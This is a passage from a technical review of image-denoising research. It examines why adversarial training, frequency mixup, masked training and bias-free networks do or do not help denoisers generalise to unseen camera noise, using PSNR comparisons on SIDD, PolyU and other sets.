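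A larger network does not necessarily do better on unseen cameras. The full-size NAFNet, with 115.7 million parameters, reaches 40.30 dB on SIDD but only 36.23 dB on the unseen sets, a decibel below the reduced version with 7.5 million. Restormer, with 26.1 million parameters, scores 40.02 dB on SIDD and 38.17 dB on the unseen sets. DnCNN with AFM-B has 0.7 million parameters and beats Restormer on the unseen sets by 0.39 dB.

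### Does PGD fail because its noise is unrealistic?

Ryou and colleagues suggest that the results are opposite because PGD creates synthetic noise, whereas frequency mixup keeps the properties of real noise, since the mixed image lies between a real noisy image and its denoised version. They did not test this hypothesis. The comparison table is consistent with it, but PGD and AFM differ in too many ways for the table to prove it.

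One problem with this hypothesis is that spatial mixup also produces images between the noisy and the denoised one but helps very little, so lying between the two is not enough. The hypothesis may still be right, because a camera filters the noise when it fills in missing colours from neighbouring pixels, much as a frequency mask does. A spatial mask can give each pixel an arbitrary share of its noise, which no camera does.

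Results on artificial noise also fit the hypothesis poorly. Ryou and colleagues added Gaussian or Poisson noise, at levels from 0 to 55/255, to the clean images in SIDD's validation set. AFM-B raised DnCNN's score from 27.85 to 31.80 dB on Gaussian noise and from 27.47 to 31.86 dB on Poisson noise. These gains of about 4 dB are much larger than the gain on real cameras, although the noise is synthetic. The gain may depend on the range of noise spectra in training. A mask that weakens the low frequencies of correlated camera noise makes it more like white noise, so AFM may train the denoiser on noise partway between SIDD's noise and Gaussian noise.

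The best evidence for realism is a comparison of frequency maps. DnCNN leaves noise in some parts of the spectrum when it denoises a hard training image, and its output for a PolyU photograph looks similar. This suggests that AFM causes the same failure as an unfamiliar camera, but the comparison uses only a few example pictures.

There are other possible explanations for PGD's failure. A PGD perturbation can increase the total noise, which AFM's filter cannot do to the noise estimate. The PGD training may also have used too large a budget, or a loss without ordinary images. Running PGD on the mask values would help separate these explanations, because it would limit PGD to filtered camera noise. If PGD then helped as much as AFM, the search method could not have caused the original failure. Training with PGD at several small budgets would show whether its perturbations are harmful even when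 small. Neither test seems to have been published.

### Tests since 2024

Three of the researchers behind AFM retested it in *Learning to Translate Noise for Robust Image Denoising*, whose conference version appeared in 2026. They used their published code to train a larger, 29.1-million-parameter NAFNet and added three test sets from OPPO, Sony and Xiaomi phones. AFM raised the average over eight unseen sets only from 38.43 to 38.55 dB. Scores rose on six sets, by up to 0.62 dB on CC, but fell by 0.57 dB on iPhone and 0.34 dB on Sony.

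On the five sets from the 2024 paper, the gain shrank from 1.00 to about 0.14 dB. Much of the difference comes from a better baseline. Without AFM, the larger NAFNet scores 40.25 dB on iPhone, compared with 37.75 dB for the reduced version, so it doesn't have the failure that AFM repaired in the smaller model. The comparison is also imperfect because the baseline uses officially published weights, while the researchers trained the AFM version themselves.

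The published AFM model averaged 39.07 dB on the eight sets, more than any of the much larger networks trained normally on SIDD, such as Restormer with 38.78 dB. The comparison doesn't include a normally trained DnCNN, so it shows that the model works well on three more phones but not how much AFM contributed to that result.

The same tests include three denoisers, DANet, C2N and PNGAN, that learned from artificially generated camera noise. Their noise generators train against a different kind of adversary, a network trained to distinguish generated noise from real noise. This pushes the generators towards realistic noise, whether or not it is hard to remove. The next table compares these three with the other denoisers. We calculated their unseen averages from the scores on the individual sets.

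| Denoiser | SIDD | Average of eight unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| NAFNet | 39.97 | 38.43 |
| NAFNet with AFM | 39.83 | 38.55 |
| Restormer | 40.02 | 38.78 |
| Published AFM model | 38.29 | 39.07 |
| DANet | 39.47 | 38.84 |
| C2N noise, DIDN denoiser | 35.36 | 39.07 |
| PNGAN noise, MIRNet denoiser | 39.98 | 38.46 |
| NAFNet with noise translation | 39.24 | 39.94 |

C2N, which is designed to generate realistic noise rather than difficult noise, matches AFM on the unseen sets but is almost 3 dB worse on SIDD. PNGAN is also designed for realism, but on the unseen sets it is half a decibel lower, about level with an ordinary NAFNet. So realistic noise does not guarantee good results on other cameras, and hard noise is not always necessary. Because the networks differ in design and training, we cannot tell from the table how much each type of noise contributed.

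The last row shows the method the 2026 paper proposes, which uses no adversary. A small translation network first turns the camera noise into something close to white Gaussian noise, and a denoiser trained with added Gaussian noise then removes it. A cruder version skips the translation network and adds Gaussian noise of 10/255 to each photograph before denoising it. It averages 39.22 dB, slightly more than the AFM model, but its denoiser is much larger.

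*Learning to Translate Noise for Robust Image Denoising* also criticizes adversarial training, including AFM, by the same researchers, as limited by the noise seen in training. For AFM, this limit follows from the filter formula, because a mask can only reduce what is in the estimated noise. If SIDD's noise is weak at some frequency, AFM cannot prepare the network for a camera whose noise is strong there.

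Newer adversaries of this restricted kind seem rare. *Probabilistic Denoising-Enhanced ISAC for Stochastic Cluttered Mobile Environments* (2026) applies AFM to radar maps, which show the distance and speed of reflecting objects. Its adversary replaces the background noise with the worst version it can find while leaving the targets undistorted, and the denoiser trains on both the original and the altered maps. The paper does not test whether AFM helps with unfamiliar cameras.

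## What decides whether robustness carries over to unseen noise?

Yan et al. (2022) and Ryou et al. (2024) both trained DnCNN adversarially and tested it on photographs from PolyU and CC. Adversarial training raised the scores in the first study but lowered them in the second. The table compares the two experiments, with PSNR in decibels.

| | Yan and colleagues | Ryou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
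| Training noise | White Gaussian, 0 to 25/255 | Real noise from five smartphones |
| Clean training pictures | Berkeley photographs | SIDD-Medium |
| Network | Standard DnCNN | DnCNN without constant terms |
| Loss | Reconstruction term and movement penalty | Not stated |
| Attack | ObsAtk, one step, budget of 5 per pixel | PGD, budget and steps not stated |
| Normal training, PolyU / CC | 35.86 / 33.56 | 37.36 / 35.69 |
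| Adversarial training, PolyU / CC | 37.82 / 36.26 | 37.05 / 34.87 |

### Differences that could reverse the result

The training noise is the most likely cause. In white Gaussian noise, neighbouring pixels share no errors, so almost anything that adds variety to it might help with camera noise. SIDD already contains shared errors, and normal training on it scores 1.5 dB higher on PolyU and 2.1 dB higher on CC than on Gaussian noise. About three quarters of HAT's gain therefore only brought DnCNN up to the level that normal training on real noise reaches.

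The loss is a less likely cause, because adversarial-only training, which has no movement penalty, also raised the scores on both sets in 2022. If Ryou and colleagues used the same loss, something else must have caused the drop. It could be the perturbation budget, since a perturbation that is small compared with Gaussian noise of 25/255 may be large compared with the noise in a good photograph.

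The constant terms may matter too. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, found that DnCNN denoises much better at noise levels not seen in training without these terms. The 2024 baseline has no constant terms, so it already had one kind of robustness that the 2022 baseline lacked, which left less for adversarial training to add.

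No published experiment seems to change these factors one at a time. The most informative experiment would train a network with HAT on SIDD's real noise, using a budget of 5, and compare it with the same network trained normally. A gain would suggest that the loss or the budget caused the drop in 2024, while a worse result would suggest that the training noise did.

### Does an unseen noisy image lie within the attack budget?

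Yan and colleagues explained HAT's gain by arguing that a network that can handle the worst noise within the budget around each training image can also handle any other noise within that budget, including unseen types.

But an image with camera noise is rarely that close to a training image. Take one clean picture and add camera noise of level s to one copy and independent Gaussian noise of level σ to another. The two noisy copies differ per pixel by about

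√(s² + σ²)

When both levels are 15, the difference is 21 grey levels, more than four times the budget of 5. Drawing a lower Gaussian level during training helps only to a limited extent, because the difference can never fall below s, the level of the unseen noise. SIDD's noise averages about 16 grey levels, so even the clean image differs from the noisy one by about three times the budget.

The argument works better for cleaner photographs. If the camera noise is only 4 grey levels, Gaussian noise of up to 3 grey levels keeps the difference within the budget, and HAT draws such a low level for about one training image in eight. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose reproduction of HAT fell far short only on SIDD. However, the calculation assumes that the training set contains the test picture itself. Different photographs usually differ by dozens of grey levels, so the region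 around a training image almost never contains a test photograph.

This objection would also apply to test images with Gaussian noise. They lie outside every region searched in training, yet HAT makes the network more robust on them. DnCNN applies the same filters at every position in every image, so it can't learn a separate response for each training image. If training makes it less sensitive around many noisy patches, it will probably be less sensitive around other patches, perhaps including those with camera noise.

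If a change of 5 grey levels in the input moves the output by at most 4 everywhere between the Gaussian copy and the camera copy, the outputs for the two copies, which are 21 grey levels apart, can still differ by 0.8 × 21 ≈ 17 grey levels. That is more than the noise itself. General smoothness is therefore far too weak to guarantee a good result, and the network has to be insensitive to camera noise in particular.

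If all the error remaining after denoising was leftover noise, the SIDD scores imply that normal training let through about 69% of the noise and HAT about 34%. HAT's penalty covers only input changes of 5 grey levels, so it does not explain why the response to a change of 16 would halve. Researchers could investigate this by gradually blending the image copy with Gaussian noise into the copy with camera noise and measuring where each network's output begins to deteriorate.

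### Does normal training learn the noise instead of the picture?

If a denoiser relies on recognising its training noise, it will fail when the noise looks different. Adversarial training might then help by making the cues it uses to recognise that noise unreliable. Two methods that use no adversarial attacks provide evidence for the first part of this explanation.

Mohan and colleagues studied noise levels. For a given input y, a network such as DnCNN computes

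f(y) = A·y + b

where the matrix A and the vector b both depend on y. The vector b collects the effect of all the constant terms in the network's layers. Within the range of training levels it is small, and the matrix does most of the denoising. Outside the range it grows explosively, and the network removes much less noise than the image contains.

Mohan and colleagues removed every constant term, which makes b zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number:

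f(k·y) = k·f(y)

This holds because the remaining operations are weighted sums, which scale with their input, and a step that sets negative values to zero, which works the same way at any scale. If such a network cleans a picture with a contrast of 50 grey levels and noise of 10, it must do equally well, in proportion, on the same picture with a contrast of 100 and noise of 20.

They compared four network designs with and without constant (bias) terms on 68 Berkeley photographs. After training on noise levels from 0 to 10, the standard DnCNN did poorly on an example picture with a noise level of 90, while the bias-free version matched the best methods. The same difference appeared for all four designs and many training ranges.

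This may help explain HAT's largest gain. If the normally trained network for SIDD kept the usual maximum noise level of 25/255, its constant terms could have degraded its output on the noisiest phone pictures. That would also help explain why its scores varied so much between training runs.

Bias-free networks do not solve the problem of unseen noise types, though. The only other type Mohan and colleagues tested was uniform noise, which standard denoisers also handle well.

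Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) studied noise types directly in *Masked Image Training for Generalizable Deep Image Denoising*. They first trained the transformer SwinIR on microscope images of stained tissue with Gaussian noise, and found that it also denoised ordinary photographs well. They concluded that it had mainly learned the noise, because a network that relied on what it had learned about image content should have failed on the photographs.

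The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Tissue images also contain edges and flat areas, so SwinIR may have learned content that both kinds of image share. The best possible Gaussian denoiser also uses the noise statistics, so using them isn't a mistake in itself.

Their remedy is masked training, the method behind MaskDenoising. The network converts each pixel separately into a list of features. Training then deletes roughly 75 to 85% of these lists at random, and the network has to fill in the gaps from the rest. A second mask hides features inside the transformer's attention layers during both training and testing. Without this second mask, the network's output is too bright when it receives a complete picture.

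Chen and colleagues trained all networks only on Gaussian noise at 15/255 and tested them on other types. The table gives PSNR in decibels on Kodak24 for the weakest and strongest noise of each type. The last column shows how much PSNR the same transformer gains from masking.

| Test noise | DnCNN | Transformer | With masking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle, weakest | 30.74 | 29.84 | 31.22 | 1.38 |
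| Speckle, strongest | 25.22 | 24.44 | 29.10 | 4.66 |
| Poisson, weakest | 28.41 | 27.70 | 30.59 | 2.89 |
| Poisson, strongest | 19.65 | 19.45 | 25.46 | 6.01 |
| Correlated, weakest | 29.63 | 29.34 | 29.55 | 0.21 |
| Correlated, strongest | 25.70 | 25.46 | 27.27 | 1.81 |
| Salt-and-pepper, weakest | 24.75 | 25.36 | 30.52 | 5.16 |
| Salt-and-pepper, strongest | 15.47 | 16.46 | 22.48 | 6.02 |
| Simulated camera noise | 29.44 | 28.89 | 29.44 | 0.55 |

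The gains are large, but much of the test noise is stronger than the training noise. The speckle noise, for instance, amounts to about 18 to 26 grey levels at a mid-grey pixel. Networks trained at a single noise level do badly on stronger noise of any type, so these results don't separate the effect of an unfamiliar noise type from that of an unfamiliar level.

Correlated noise helps to separate the two. Chen and colleagues made it by averaging white noise over 3×3 pixels, which divides its level by three. Their weakest version went from 40 grey levels to about 13, slightly below the training level. Masking gains only 0.21 dB on this noise, and on another of their test sets it loses 0.47 dB. The strongest version ends up at about 18 grey levels, where masking gains 1.81 dB. With this noise, masking helps mainly when the noise is stronger than in training.

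The large gains on salt-and-pepper noise may also have a simple cause. This noise replaces scattered pixels with black or white, and masked training teaches the denoiser to reconstruct scattered pixels from their surroundings.

On ten SIDD photographs, masking raised a Gaussian-trained network's score from 32.11 to 33.01 dB. A network trained without masks on just two real pairs from SIDD scored 38.36 dB. The test pictures came from SIDD's ten scenes, so they probably resembled the training pictures, but the difference is so large that the type of training noise must matter a great deal.

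Chen and colleagues also compared the networks' internal features. In the deep layers of the normally trained transformer, the features for Gaussian and Poisson noise were quite different, whereas in the masked network they were similar. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that similar features cause a network to remove both types of noise well, because any network that removes both well may end up with similar features.

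Masking shows the same reversal as adversarial training. It helped after training on Gaussian noise, but in the 2024 experiments on SIDD it lowered the average score on unseen noise by about half a decibel. Real training noise may make such methods less useful in general, but the two tests of masking are not equivalent. Ryou and colleagues describe masking only the features after DnCNN's first layer. Chen and colleagues also used a second mask, which is hard to build into a convolutional network, and found that their transformer lost 2.8 dB on mixed noise without it.

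Nobody seems to have shown that adversarial training makes a denoiser rely less on noise cues and more on picture content. Repeating the tissue experiment with HAT would begin to test this. If HAT has this effect, a network trained with it on tissue images should do worse on ordinary photographs than a normally trained one.

### Do the attacks supply correlated noise?

Noise is harder to remove when it is correlated between pixels. In the test by Chen and colleagues, DnCNN had an error of 8.4 on the weakest correlated noise, which was about 13 grey levels. On the same photographs, the DnCNN trained by Yan and colleagues had an error of only 4.7 on white noise of 15 grey levels. The correlated noise was weaker but left almost twice the error, although the two networks were trained differently.

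An adversarial perturbation could supply some of the missing correlation. ObsAtk computes the perturbation from the network's gradient, which combines information from neighbouring pixels, so it is unlikely to be white. HAT would then be an indirect way of training on more varied noise. If so, adversarial training should add little to SIDD's noise, which is already correlated, though this would not explain a drop.

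Random frequency mixup offers some support, because it varies only the correlations in the training noise and still helped on unfamiliar cameras.

Cheng and colleagues' tests on artificial noise suggest that correlated perturbations are not the main source of HAT's benefit. If they were, we would expect HAT's lead to be largest on correlated noise. At the strongest noise levels, its lead was smallest on correlated noise and largest on Poisson noise, in which each pixel's error is independent of its neighbours'.

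A direct test would be to measure the frequency spectrum of the perturbations during HAT, then train on random noise with the same spectrum and strength. This noise would have the same correlations as the perturbations but would not target the network's weaknesses. If the camera scores stayed the same, the attack would be unnecessary. Neither step seems to have been published.

### Does the denoiser simply smooth more?

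A denoiser that reacts less to small changes in its input usually smooths more. The extra smoothing helps if the network would otherwise leave noise in the image, but hurts if little noise would be left and it removes detail instead.

A blind denoiser has to determine how much to smooth. Mohan and colleagues found that the network computes each output pixel as a weighted average of input pixels, with weights that follow the edges in the picture. As the noise level rises, the average covers a larger area. The network must therefore estimate the noise level in some way, and correlated noise can make that estimate wrong.

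Suppose that it judges the level by the differences between neighbouring pixels. In white noise of level s, these differences have a standard deviation of √2·s, or about 1.41s. If the noise is an average over 3×3 pixels, two neighbours share six of the nine values that go into each, so their correlation is ⅔. The differences then measure only

√(2 · (1 − ⅔)) · s ≈ 0.82s

The strongest correlated noise in the masked-training test, about 18 grey levels, would look to the network like white noise of less than 11 grey levels. The network would therefore smooth too little, and a training method that made it smooth more would raise its score without teaching it anything about camera noise.

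There are signs of this on SIDD. In the example pictures from 2022, the normally trained DnCNN left much of the noise in place. In the masked-training experiment, a normally trained network scored 32.11 dB, but it was trained only at a noise level of 15/255, not across a range of levels. The blind DnCNN of Yan and colleagues scored only 27.20 dB after normal training. The networks and test images differ, but a normally trained denoiser that assumes a suitable noise level may achieve much of HAT's apparent gain on SIDD.

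Of these explanations, smoothing also best accounts for the different results in 2022 and 2024. On PolyU and CC, Gaussian-trained denoisers had noise left to remove. The SIDD-trained DnCNN was already close to the clean picture on unfamiliar cameras, so extra smoothing could easily do more harm by removing detail than good by removing noise. The gains from adversarial frequency mixup show that this network could still improve, but not necessarily by smoothing more.

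Two results do not fit the idea that HAT helps by smoothing more. Adversarial-only training should smooth more than HAT but helped less, and the HAT network that Cheng and colleagues trained apparently left a lot of noise in the SIDD images. Running normally trained and HAT-trained networks on noise-free photographs would show how much detail each removes. A fairer comparison for HAT would be a normally trained denoiser that assumes a slightly higher noise level than it estimates.

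### What classifiers suggest

Researchers have studied the same question more thoroughly in classifiers, using photographs with artificial noise, blur, fog and other common corruptions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under attack and under random noise have the same origin. A classifier that often fails on noisy versions of an image must have a decision boundary near that image, and an attack only has to find it. Adversarial training improved their classifiers on many corruptions but made them worse on fog and reduced contrast. Training with Gaussian noise had similar effects.

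Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*, found that well-tuned training with random noise was very effective against unseen corruptions. Training against a network that learned to generate the most harmful noise improved robustness a little further. Similarly, in frequency mixup for denoisers, random masks helped without an adversary.

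*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) found that adversarial training makes classifiers more robust to common corruptions if the perturbation budget is chosen for that purpose. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether it helps. The paper also found that classifiers trained with Gaussian noise at one strength overfit to that strength, much as Ning and colleagues found for denoisers trained at one noise level.

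The lesson about budgets probably applies to denoisers too, so the missing budget in the 2024 experiment is a serious gap. The size and even the direction of the effect may differ for denoisers, because a denoiser, unlike a classifier, has to reproduce fine texture. Classifier tests also include corruptions such as fog and blur, which have no counterpart in tests of camera noise.

### Newer denoisers that use no attacks

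Several denoisers from 2025 and 2026 are designed to handle unseen noise without adversarial training. *IDF* restricts its network to replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights the network chooses for that pixel. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so a flat area keeps its brightness whatever the noise is. The network cubes the weights before scaling them, which favours the largest weights and so protects detail. For example, raw weights of 2, 1 and 1 become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, instead of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 with scaling alone.

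*IDF* repeats this averaging several times and can stop early when little noise remains. It also divides its input by the input's overall strength before extracting features, so that the features depend less on the noise level. The network has only about 40,000 parameters and was trained on Gaussian noise at 15/255, yet it reportedly does well on several types of artificial noise and on photographs from phones and larger cameras. This fits the idea that ordinary networks have enough freedom to learn the training noise too closely. It also fits the smoothing explanation, because the repeated averaging adapts the amount of smoothing to each picture.

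*Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching* (2025) keeps the denoiser unchanged and first transforms unfamiliar noise towards the Gaussian noise the denoiser was trained on. In the paper's examples, this greatly improves the output of DMID, a strong diffusion-based Gaussian denoiser, on random impulse noise and real camera noise. The improvement suggests that DMID failed because of the form of the noise, not because it had learned too little about images. The noise translation network in *Learning to Translate Noise for Robust Image Denoising* supports the same conclusion. However, Gaussian denoisers remove some kinds of non-Gaussian noise but fail on periodic noise, such as regular stripes.

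*InDeed* models the picture more explicitly by splitting it into components. Trained on Gaussian noise from 0 to 75/255, it beat the denoisers RONet and VIRNet on 23 of 24 measures on SIDD and PolyU without retraining. This gives some support to the idea that learning picture content helps with unseen noise, although the wide range of noise levels in training may also have helped. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) extends the work of Mohan and colleagues to a more modern convolutional network, but it deals with Gaussian noise, so it adds no evidence about unfamiliar types of noise.

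These denoisers show that a network can improve on unseen noise without training on attacks. Whether it can do so without becoming robust to attacks is still unknown, because there seem to be no published results for *IDF* or masked networks under ObsAtk. If one of these networks did well on camera noise but failed badly under attack, robustness to attacks would not be necessary for handling unseen noise. If all of them turned out to be robust, the link that Yan and colleagues proposed would look much stronger, even if adversarial training were only one way to achieve robustness.
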